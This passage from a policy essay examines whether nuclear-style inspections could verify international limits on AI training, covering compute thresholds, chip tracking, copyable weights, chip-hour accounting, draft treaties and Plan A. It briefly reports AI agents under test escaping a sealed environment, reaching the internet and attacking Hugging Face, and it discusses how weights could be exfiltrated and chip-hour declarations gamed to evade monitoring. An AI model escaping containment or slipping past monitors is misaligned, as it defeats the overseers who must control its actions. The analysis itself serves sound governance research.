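Some of the hardware has precedents. Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on one of its gaming cards, a restriction similar to the one Shavit needs, though it lapsed in 2021 and the company had to reinstate it. By 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the component that checks a chip's firmware. Caliptra does not record any training, but because its design is public, a suspicious government can look for hidden weaknesses in it.

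Governments have gone further with compute thresholds. Belfield describes rules in the United States and the European Union, and a draft law in China, that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard. The American rules came from an executive order that required developers to report their largest runs and data centres, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Such rules depend on companies' own reports, and nobody inspects the chips to check that the reports are complete.

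American export controls, in force since October 2022, limit who may buy the most advanced chips. They give governments a reason to trace chips, and Belfield regards them as the beginning of a non-proliferation system. In September 2024, however, he still listed a chip register, custody records, random audits and data-centre inspections as future steps, and thought building the institutions might take years or decades.

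Shavit suggests that companies could start practising sooner by publishing hashes of their training transcripts and letting outsiders rehearse chip inspections in their data centres. Sastry and colleagues also call for trials and cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested whether seismographs could detect nuclear explosions.

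## The case that copyable weights break the comparison

Soviet spies copied the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and a reprocessing plant to produce the plutonium before it could test its own bomb in 1949. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has no equivalent work left to do, because the weights are the product of the training run.

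Sastry and colleagues compare training with enrichment themselves, but they accept the point about copying. They class trained models, data and algorithms as "non-rivalrous" goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Other writers think nuclear inspections are a poor template for AI altogether, partly because trained models are easy to copy.

### The critics

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the system around the IAEA as an export cartel. Its members supply nuclear materials to some countries for energy and refuse them to countries that want weapons. The cartel only works if outsiders cannot get the materials elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, and Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers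 of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms mean developers need fewer chips. Trained models are even harder to withhold, because they are software and companies profit from making them widely available.

Much of this is an argument against export controls. An inspector who checks training runs needs to know where the chips are, but doesn't have to keep them out of a country. Smuggling makes chips harder to locate, but a Chinese chip factory wouldn't be a major obstacle if China had agreed to let inspectors count its output. The remark about trained models is more damaging, because it applies no matter how well inspectors count the chips.

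Klyman and Piliero accept more of the comparison. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), they agree that an advanced model requires chips much as a bomb requires enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and that governments might control who can build the most advanced models. But they consider it "next to impossible" to stop a finished model from spreading. A state that helps another build a nuclear programme has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies can notice fairly easily.

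Klyman and Piliero would rather have states agree on how to behave. One of their precedents is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which requires each navy to warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest that a similar agreement could require notice of large training runs. So even these critics want states to tell each other about training, although they do not say how anyone would check that the notices were complete.

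In a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a nuclear policy researcher, argue that governments can track and account for nuclear material much better than the components of AI. They also point out that states developed nuclear weapons under tight control, while private companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) quotes their view that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

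Panda and LaRoche also think people overrate the nuclear system. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to build them anyway. If this reading is right, an AI agency with inspections as good as the IAEA's would still achieve less than its supporters hope, because inspections were only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In a podcast the following month, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

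The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects to treating AI as a type of weapon. NIPP (2026) calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" verification to a general-purpose technology, and thinks countries are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This would be a good objection to a plan for counting models, but Shavit and Baker want to count chips, which are among the inputs NIPP lists.

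Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She lists the usual objections, including that AI is digital and hard to detect, and replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. A researcher who finds that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI has learned something important. This justifies studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to copy nuclear inspections. The number of works also doesn't show that researchers favour the comparison. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so her sample probably contains few writers who reject the comparison outright.

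### No conservation law

The objection about copying can be put more exactly than most of the critics put it. Inspectors can put a ceiling on the uranium a state holds, but the corresponding limits for AI are much weaker:

uranium held ≤ opening stock + production + imports

different models in existence ≤ models at the start + models trained since

copies of any one model: no upper limit

An inspector who knows how many models developers have trained still doesn't know how many copies exist or who holds them. The count of models treats a fine-tuned version as the same model as the original.

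Accounting does not reveal the theft of weights either. A material balance can reveal stolen uranium because the uranium is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place. The copy also needs no further training, whereas producing a second kilogram of 90% uranium takes another 193 separative work units.

Copyable weights make disarmament very hard to verify. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the highly enriched uranium that the government declared with the amount its plant could have made. If a developer deleted a model's weights in front of inspectors, they still could not rule out a hidden copy. Even a perfect record of the training run would not help, since it would only show that the weights had once existed.

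However, verifying training would still limit the development of other models. The critics have shown that inspectors would lose control of a model once it existed, but this does not refute the supporters' main claim, which is about models that nobody has trained yet.

How much the lack of a ceiling matters depends on the agreement's purpose. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a certain size and accept monitoring of it. Both could keep developing AI, and the aim would be to avoid surprises. Extra copies of a declared model would do little harm to this agreement, because each side would already know that the other had the model and could prepare for it. Copying is a much greater threat to an agreement meant to keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists, since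 one unnoticed copy could defeat it.

### Copying, hiding and running

Writers on this subject often say that weights can be copied and hidden at almost no cost. Take a model with a trillion weights, about fourteen times as many as the 70-billion-weight example used earlier. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, it fills one terabyte. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

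or a little over 13 minutes. Now compare the training run. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, and every weight for every token, the run took

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single H100 would need about 7,100 years for this training run, and 20,000 of them would need about 130 days. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training in proportion but leaves the file the same size. Even if the model used only a twentieth of its weights for each token, training it would take a single H100 more than 350 years.

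Hiding the file is as easy as copying it. A drive in a drawer uses no electricity and gives off no heat or radiation, so no satellite or border detector would find it. Encrypted weights also look like random data.

Running the model is more expensive. The chips have to hold all the weights in memory, along with some working data. With 141 gigabytes on each chip, as on Nvidia's H200, the calculation is

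1,000 / 141 ≈ 7.1

so a copy needs at least eight chips. That is one server, at a cost of perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. The owner can compress the weights to 4 bits each, usually with some loss of quality, and then four chips are enough. Shavit worried about people running forbidden models on gaming cards, but a card with 24 gigabytes of memory holds only a fortieth or so of this model at 8 bits. At least 42 such cards would have to work together, which is beyond most hobbyists but not beyond a company or a criminal group.

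| Task | Rough requirement for a trillion-weight model |
|---|---|
| Train it | 20,000 H100s for 130 days |
| Copy it | 13 minutes on a fast connection |
| Hide it | One drive |
| Run one copy | Eight chips with 141 GB each |

"Almost no cost" is therefore a fair description of copying and hiding weights. It is also roughly fair for running a single copy, compared with training, since the eight chips in the table would have needed almost 900 years to train the model. But a violator would need many thousands of chips to serve millions of users or run a huge number of copies at once. Someone who has stolen weights can hide them indefinitely, but would find it harder to hide their use on that scale.

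### How well developers guard their weights

If a leaked model cannot be recovered, preventing the first leak matters a great deal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes five levels of protection. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can probably stop skilled professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations. RAND concluded that protection against the most capable attackers would require much more investment over the following years.

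Levels 4 and 5 matter most for an agreement between rivals, because a rival government is the most dangerous thief. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had strengthened its security against criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim it could stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company.

Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spying defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb. Ord expects that important AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory with security as strict as that of Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Weights should be easier to protect than ideas, because people can carry ideas in their heads but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. However, a spy who did get the weights out would have the finished model.

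Nuclear-armed states guard their weapons with soldiers and build them to prevent unauthorised use. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts this with AI companies, whose business depends on rapid and widespread distribution. The contrast is a little too strong, because most of the leading companies keep the weights in their data centres and let customers use the models over the internet. But those data centres must be connected to the outside world, and a company with customers on several continents will probably keep copies of the weights in several places.

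In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for information that would help with their task, not model weights, but developers have to rely on similar barriers to keep weights from getting out.

One proposed defence exploits the size of the file. If a data centre limits how much data can leave it, stealing a terabyte takes much longer:

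| Outgoing rate available to the thief | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Text takes up very little room, so the limit on outgoing data can be strict. A data centre that sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second. If the limit is 10% above that, a thief can use the spare 3.2 megabits per second and needs 29 days to send the whole file, or about half as long after compressing the weights to 4 bits each. A data centre that also sends out video needs a far higher limit. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced an early version of such limits. They give security staff time to notice a theft over the network, but they don't stop an employee from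 carrying the weights out on a drive.

Inspections could make the weights harder to protect. Shavit's scheme requires developers to save copies of the weights during training, and a copy from near the end of a run is almost as good as the finished model. A developer taking part would have to protect its stored transcripts as carefully as the model it sells. War on the Rocks describes this problem more generally: the access inspectors need to reassure one state can reveal weaknesses in the other.

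The greater difficulty is that these defences only work against outsiders. In arms control the suspect is usually the prover, who already has the weights. A government that wants to pass a model to its army or an ally can order the company to lift the limit on outgoing data, and even the best security will not reveal the order to a foreign inspector.

### Models that already exist

Some developers give their weights away. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the most advanced were free to download. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about four months. Even if a developer withdraws a published model, nobody can recall the copies that thousands of people may already have.

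The four-month figure does not measure how fast weights leak, though people could easily misread it that way. Developers of open-weight models usually do their own large training runs, which inspectors could check like any others. Publication is also easy to detect because it happens in the open. An agreement could forbid developers to publish models above a threshold, and inspectors could verify that rule more easily than almost any other.

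Governments can use the lag to estimate how much capability is already outside their control when an agreement begins. If open-weight models are four months behind, anyone can have roughly the abilities that the best models had four months earlier. Developers also hold newer models privately, in an unknown number of copies. An agreement to check training cannot restrict either group of existing models. Negotiators of a cutoff treaty could include existing stocks of uranium, because inspectors can weigh the material or reconstruct past production. Including existing weights would mean trusting owners to report what they hold.

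Checks on training can therefore only prevent abilities that no existing model has. If a published model can already help someone make a biological weapon, inspecting new training runs won't prevent that kind of help. Horowitz and Kahn go further, arguing that if open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling a small group of companies would not limit the uses that matter. Whether open-weight models are that good is an open question, and a lag in general ability does not show whether they are good enough at a particular dangerous skill.

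Existing stocks may matter less over time in a contest between states. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. An army with last year's model is at a disadvantage against one with this year's. But a model that could help a terrorist in 2026 could still do so in 2036, unless someone had developed a defence by then. Highly enriched uranium also keeps for decades, but the amount is fixed, and inspectors can look for it.

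### Stopping the first copy

Supporters of checking training can accept most of this and reply that theft is a security problem, which developers and governments have to solve with or without an arms agreement, and that nobody can steal or publish a model that was never trained. Copying even strengthens their case in one respect, because stopping a training run prevents every copy anyone would have made of the model, while stopping the production of a kilogram of enriched uranium prevents only that kilogram.

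The same reasoning makes failure much more expensive. Suppose violators attempt five forbidden runs, and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one run escapes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If five violators each ran a secret enrichment plant of equal size and one plant escaped detection, it would produce a fifth of the planned uranium. A single training run that escapes detection can supply all five violators and anyone else they choose. To reduce the chance that any of the five runs escapes to about 5%, inspectors would need a 99% chance of catching each one.

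Nuclear inspectors have at least a week to detect diverted material before it can be made into a bomb part, and months if the material is low-enriched uranium. Finished weights can be copied to another country within 15 minutes, so AI inspectors have to find a training run before it ends.

Shavit's formula suggests that neither requirement adds many inspections for the largest runs. Raising the probability of detection from 90% to 99% doubles the number of inspections. Shavit's remedy for late detection, setting H at a quarter of the threshold, multiplies the number by about four. In his example of a million H100s and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the two changes together raise the number of chips inspected each month from 12 to about 100. The calculation holds only if inspectors know about all the chips and can recognise a false transcript.

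The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty is a precedent for leaving out what inspectors cannot check. Early that year, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes. It moved American and Soviet tests underground, but both countries kept testing there for decades. An agreement that covered training but not stored weights could likewise be worth having, as long as nobody mistook it for control of the weights.

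Whether the supporters' reply holds depends mainly on whether the agreement bans the largest training runs or only supervises them. Under a ban, developers who comply train no models above the threshold. If no such model existed when the ban began, and the dangerous abilities do require a run of that size, there is no dangerous model to steal from them. Easy copying then matters only if a forbidden run escapes detection.

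However, governments' rules so far allow training runs above their thresholds, subject to conditions such as reporting. Belfield's plan would also let compliant countries buy the most advanced chips and train on them. Under rules like these, several companies would legally hold the most capable models in their data centres, and a single theft could give one of those models to a country that had never trained any. Inspectors could examine every training run in the world, find no violations, and still miss the stolen model, because they would have to inspect the chips running it.

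## The case for monitoring all large uses of AI chips

Some researchers focus on hardware but want inspectors to account for everything that large clusters do, including inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) has a similarly broad list of claims worth checking, which covers the training run, safety tests, the uses of a model at inference time, and the size and speed of the chips used for both training and inference.

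*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which followed Baker's nuclear study by two years, covers any activity that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Baker and his co-authors assume that some states will try hard to hide violations. One rule they consider would require developers to test future models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely. An inspector who monitored only training could not enforce that rule, because wide deployment happens after training and consists of inference.

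### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors check that declarations of chip use are accurate and that the declared uses follow the rules, and they check that no large use has gone undeclared. Each task has two parts. The nuclear counterparts in the last column are approximate.

| What inspectors check | AI example | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
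| The declaration is accurate | Confirm which data, code and computation produced a model | Weigh and sample declared uranium |
| The declared use follows the rules | Confirm the results of safety tests | Measure the enrichment level |
| A known site has no large undeclared use | Compare the declared work with the work the chips could have done | Draw up the material balance |
| No large site is missing | Search satellite images and suppliers' records | Search for undeclared plants |

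Test results are worthless if the developer gives inspectors a different model from the one it deploys, so a large part of the work is establishing what the chips actually ran. Baker and colleagues add that a rule may be bad even if compliance with it is perfectly verified. For example, proof that a model stayed under a FLOP limit does not show that the model is safe.

They describe six sources of evidence. The chips could keep records of what they run. Devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, so analysts could check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Power meters and similar sensors could show how hard a cluster is working. Separate, physically secured chips could repeat samples of the declared work, as in Shavit's scheme. The remaining evidence would come from whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

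Baker and colleagues call these sources "layers" and think that each one, fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. That would give inspectors a lot of redundancy, but the six are not fully independent. The cable devices and the power sensors would need trusted clusters (Shavit's term for chips that both sides have judged safe) to analyse the data they collect, so one hidden flaw in those clusters could defeat both. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

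### Counting chip-hours

Inspectors who check training are like nuclear inspectors who track enriched uranium, or at least the moment it is produced. Under the broader proposal to monitor all large uses of AI chips, the chips are the centrifuges, and inspectors control them and record every hour they run.

This gives AI inspectors something close to a material balance, because a chip that spends an hour on one job cannot spend the same hour on another. The total is therefore fixed by the number of chips and the length of the period:

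chip-hours unaccounted for = (chips × hours) − (declared training + declared inference + other declared work + idle time)

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 72 million chip-hours. The company declares 40 million for training, 28 million for inference, and 2.5 million for repairs and idle time, which leaves 1.5 million unaccounted for, or about 2%. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those missing hours could perform

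1.5 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Measurement error causes the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants. Small diversions also add up, since a cheater can save the weights at the end of each month and continue training from them the next. A year of missing hours at this rate would total 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nobody can stockpile chip-hours the way they can uranium, because an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. Chip-hours also leave behind nothing like the drums of depleted uranium that let inspectors reconstruct South Africa's production, so inspectors have to measure the work while it happens or rely on records from someone who did.

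A developer could also declare a real job and exaggerate how long it took. If a job needs 8 million chip-hours and the developer reports 10 million, the records account for every chip-hour, but 2 million are available for undeclared work. A power meter would not reveal this, because the chips would be busy the whole time. To catch it, inspectors need to know how efficiently the declared job should have run on that hardware. Baker and colleagues list such predictions among the problems that still need research.

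### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it, has written a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to prevent anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council, and each could independently check the other's compliance.

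The draft sets two thresholds for training. The last two columns convert them into time on H100s at the same realistic speed as before.

| Training computation | Rule above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | 5 years | 29 days |

These limits are low enough that developers could not train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b again. Scher and colleagues estimate that training them took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively. The prohibited level is also a little below the thousands of chips running for several months that Baker and colleagues considered. A thousand chips could reach that level in a month, so verification would have to be more sensitive than the kind they studied. Scher and colleagues choose low limits because nobody knows how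 much training would produce dangerous abilities.

Shavit's random inspections would have to cover about 6,300 chips a month to catch a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP among a million H100s. The draft agreement would instead keep the chips under continuous watch. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence, power consumption and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have constant physical access at first, and later rely more on tamper-resistant features in the chips. The early steps need little new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, explains that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing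 cameras to make sure none leave.

The limit of 16 fits the training rules well, because a site that size would need five years to reach the prohibited level. It does much less to prevent the use of stolen weights. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-weight model described earlier at 8 bits per weight, so a thief could run a copy without using a monitored site.

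Scher and colleagues propose monitoring all large uses of AI chips mainly to restrict training. Inspectors would first establish whether a cluster is running existing models, which the proposed agreement allows, or training new ones. This approach depends on stopping training before anyone produces a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. After that, they say, governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. Negotiators starting now would have to decide whether any existing model is already that dangerous.

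An agreement with limits in FLOP also has to specify whether further training of an existing model is added to the original run's total. If it is, nobody may fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, because it is already over the limit. If each new run starts from zero, an owner could train the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example on another 24 billion tokens without asking permission. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods. They consider innovations that make fine-tuning or inference much more effective a major risk to the agreement, partly because these could arrive with little warning.

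That worry leads to their most controversial proposal, a ban on some AI research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which a limit on chips would not prevent. Thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, whereas nuclear safeguards mostly count material.

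Scher and colleagues' first precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The preamble of their agreement follows the treaty's, and they would leave many technical details to annexes, much as states settled the details of safeguards separately with the IAEA. They also cite START I, which took nine years to negotiate, and a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, as an example of states giving up a weapon in advance. They caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop four more states from getting nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues think even one failure would be intolerable with superintelligence, so their agreement has to work better than the treaty it is mainly modeled on.

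### What the limits are for

States might sign such an agreement for quite different reasons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions AI that escapes human control, engineered pandemics, military AI that undermines deterrence, and unemployment. Signatories would need to agree on their reasons for the limit, as well as the limit itself, before they could judge whether relaxing it was safe.

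The reasons for monitoring AI also affect what inspectors need to see. A cap on training addresses the risk of a future superintelligence fairly directly, although Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath the cap. But companies replace workers by running models, so a government worried about unemployment would want to know about inference.

Finke compared the exit terms of earlier agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None of these agreements defines success or ends when states achieve it. Their exit terms mostly describe how a dissatisfied state can leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising the limit. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four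 months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and Finke chose the notice period to match so that signatories could respond to an outsider that began building one.

However, signatories would already have their data centres. Once the notice period ended, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues accept that breakout time stays short while the chips exist. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, but they want to preserve the uses of AI that this would end.

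### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, proposes a more drastic response to breakout in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The group presents the proposal, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders in the meantime.

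*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author had a small part in the project, lists the rules for hardware. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register with their governments and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and there would have to be a way to prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely at any time. According to an unofficial guide, *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country would publicly declare its computing and new training would pause, probably with checks that chips were doing only inference.

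| | Six layers | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Verify whatever rules states choose | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Approach superintelligence slowly and openly |
| Hardware watched | Thousands of chips used for months | Any group larger than 16 H100s | Chips from factory to data centre |
| AI research | Keep it confidential | Ban the dangerous part | Publish it |

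The ability to halt a rival's chips is part of what the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, argues that the collapse of the deal is a bigger danger than a secret project, so each side should be able to limit the damage in advance. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that making data centres deliberately vulnerable could tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike, which these data centres could not do. The objection is serious, but it concerns how states would enforce a deal. Inspectors could still count chips and audit their use even if no state could halt another's chips.

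In the group's later work, Lifland (2026) proposes a smaller first step in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. AI companies would report how much computing they devote to improving AI, to safety research and to serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research needs this accounting, even one that never mentions chips, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored hardware.

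In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe accounts in which a company would log every job with the chip-hours it used, and auditors would sort the jobs into categories. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%. They concede that the basic method is not robust enough for an agreement that gives companies a strong reason to cheat, but claim that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

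Accounts with an error of 6% could confirm a slowdown from 66% to 20%, but the error is far too large to verify the ban in the draft agreement. In the example of 100,000 H100s, 6% of the chip-hours in a single month could provide about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the prohibited level.

Companies have not yet accepted even the smaller version. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the White House and six technology companies set dates for hiring outside auditors of model safety and introducing internal controls. None of the milestones in that report requires a company to account for its chips.

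### What inspections give away

Monitoring seems affordable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's case for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, put the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and say monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. They also say that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. These figures come from the plan's supporters. Even if the cost estimates are several times too low, the risk of exposing secrets is probably a bigger problem than the expense.

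Daley makes that argument in an August 2026 essay for War on the Rocks. He draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can tell a weapon from civilian equipment, and how closely the two are mixed. A missile silo is distinctive and stands apart from ordinary industry. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may learn valuable commercial secrets by examining it. Daley thinks this problem, along with ordinary political disputes, helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system.

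AI clusters are large and visible, like missile silos, but one cluster may serve paying customers, scientists, spies and soldiers. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what job they are running. The answers also show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis and where its bottlenecks are.

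Exemptions for military clusters matter more as monitoring broadens. An inspector who checks only training could ignore a cluster that a military uses for inference, provided someone could show that it was not being used for training. A full account of chip-hours has to include that cluster, so if the state exempts it, the account has a gap of unknown size.

Summaries only partly solve the problem. Daley points out that a series of bare totals can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival can combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The rival can also keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI. If the inspected state releases less, its rival has more doubt, which politicians who dislike the agreement can use to demand more access. Daley concludes that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse.

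### Checking without revealing

Baker and colleagues partly answer this with methods designed to let inspectors check models, data and code without taking them away. Both sides would vet the device that copies traffic between chips, and a trusted cluster would compare the traffic with the declared job. As in Shavit's scheme, the rival government would learn only the result. The New START arms control treaty offers a precedent, since its inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their shape.

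The New START precedent helps less with chip-hours, because the two sides had agreed to reveal the number of warheads on a missile and only the design was secret. In AI the quantities are sensitive too, since the number of chips and how busy they are indicate what a state can do. A trusted cluster can protect the weights but still reveal the size of the programme. Even with better cryptography, both governments would have to decide whether this is acceptable. They may decide that it is, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were.

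Plan A avoids much of the difficulty by having AI companies publish most of their secrets. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". An inspector who learns about a laboratory's experiments does little harm if the laboratory publishes them anyway. But the plan is least attractive to the leading country, whose agreement matters most, because that country would lose most of its advantage in know-how. Publishing research also wouldn't make military and intelligence uses of the chips any less sensitive.

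Nobody has yet shown that confidential inspection works against a determined state. Daley calls the ability to separate proof of compliance from everything else "filterability", and says it remains conjecture whether monitoring of AI chips can achieve it against such an opponent. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, and found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But their working paper, which draws on published research, 18 interviews and their own analysis, has not been formally peer reviewed. They also say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attacks, and they expect that states could get around the chip features and the external devices until there is substantial progress.

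Engineers still lack some basic tools, including a way to confirm from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and tests that recognise data or code designed to fool a partial rerun. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 2026) similarly concluded that the tools were not ready to deploy, and that until they were, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The survey's author is a self-described non-expert who used AI heavily in preparing it.

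## What fine-tuning and distillation add after the checked run

Inspectors who check a training run can test the model that comes out of it, but whoever holds the weights can keep training them, and the new version may be able to do things the tested one could not. If the checked run determines nearly all of a model's dangerous abilities, inspectors can mostly ignore later training, but if a few days of extra training can add a great deal, a clean inspection provides much less assurance than it seems to.

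### Three kinds of further training

Developers call the first large run pretraining and the training that follows it post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers. The model learns to predict the answers just as it learned to predict text in pretraining, but from far less text. This requires examples, a few chips, and either the model's weights or a company willing to fine-tune the model. For a specialised skill, good examples may be harder to get than chips.

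Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked answers, only tasks that a computer can mark, such as maths problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a test. The model makes several attempts at each task, a program or a second model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a common method that compares each attempt with the others in its group:

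advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the group

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average score is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Developers can begin with easier problems or give partial credit, but RL clearly works best on a model that is already fairly good, which is a strong reason to think the first run matters.

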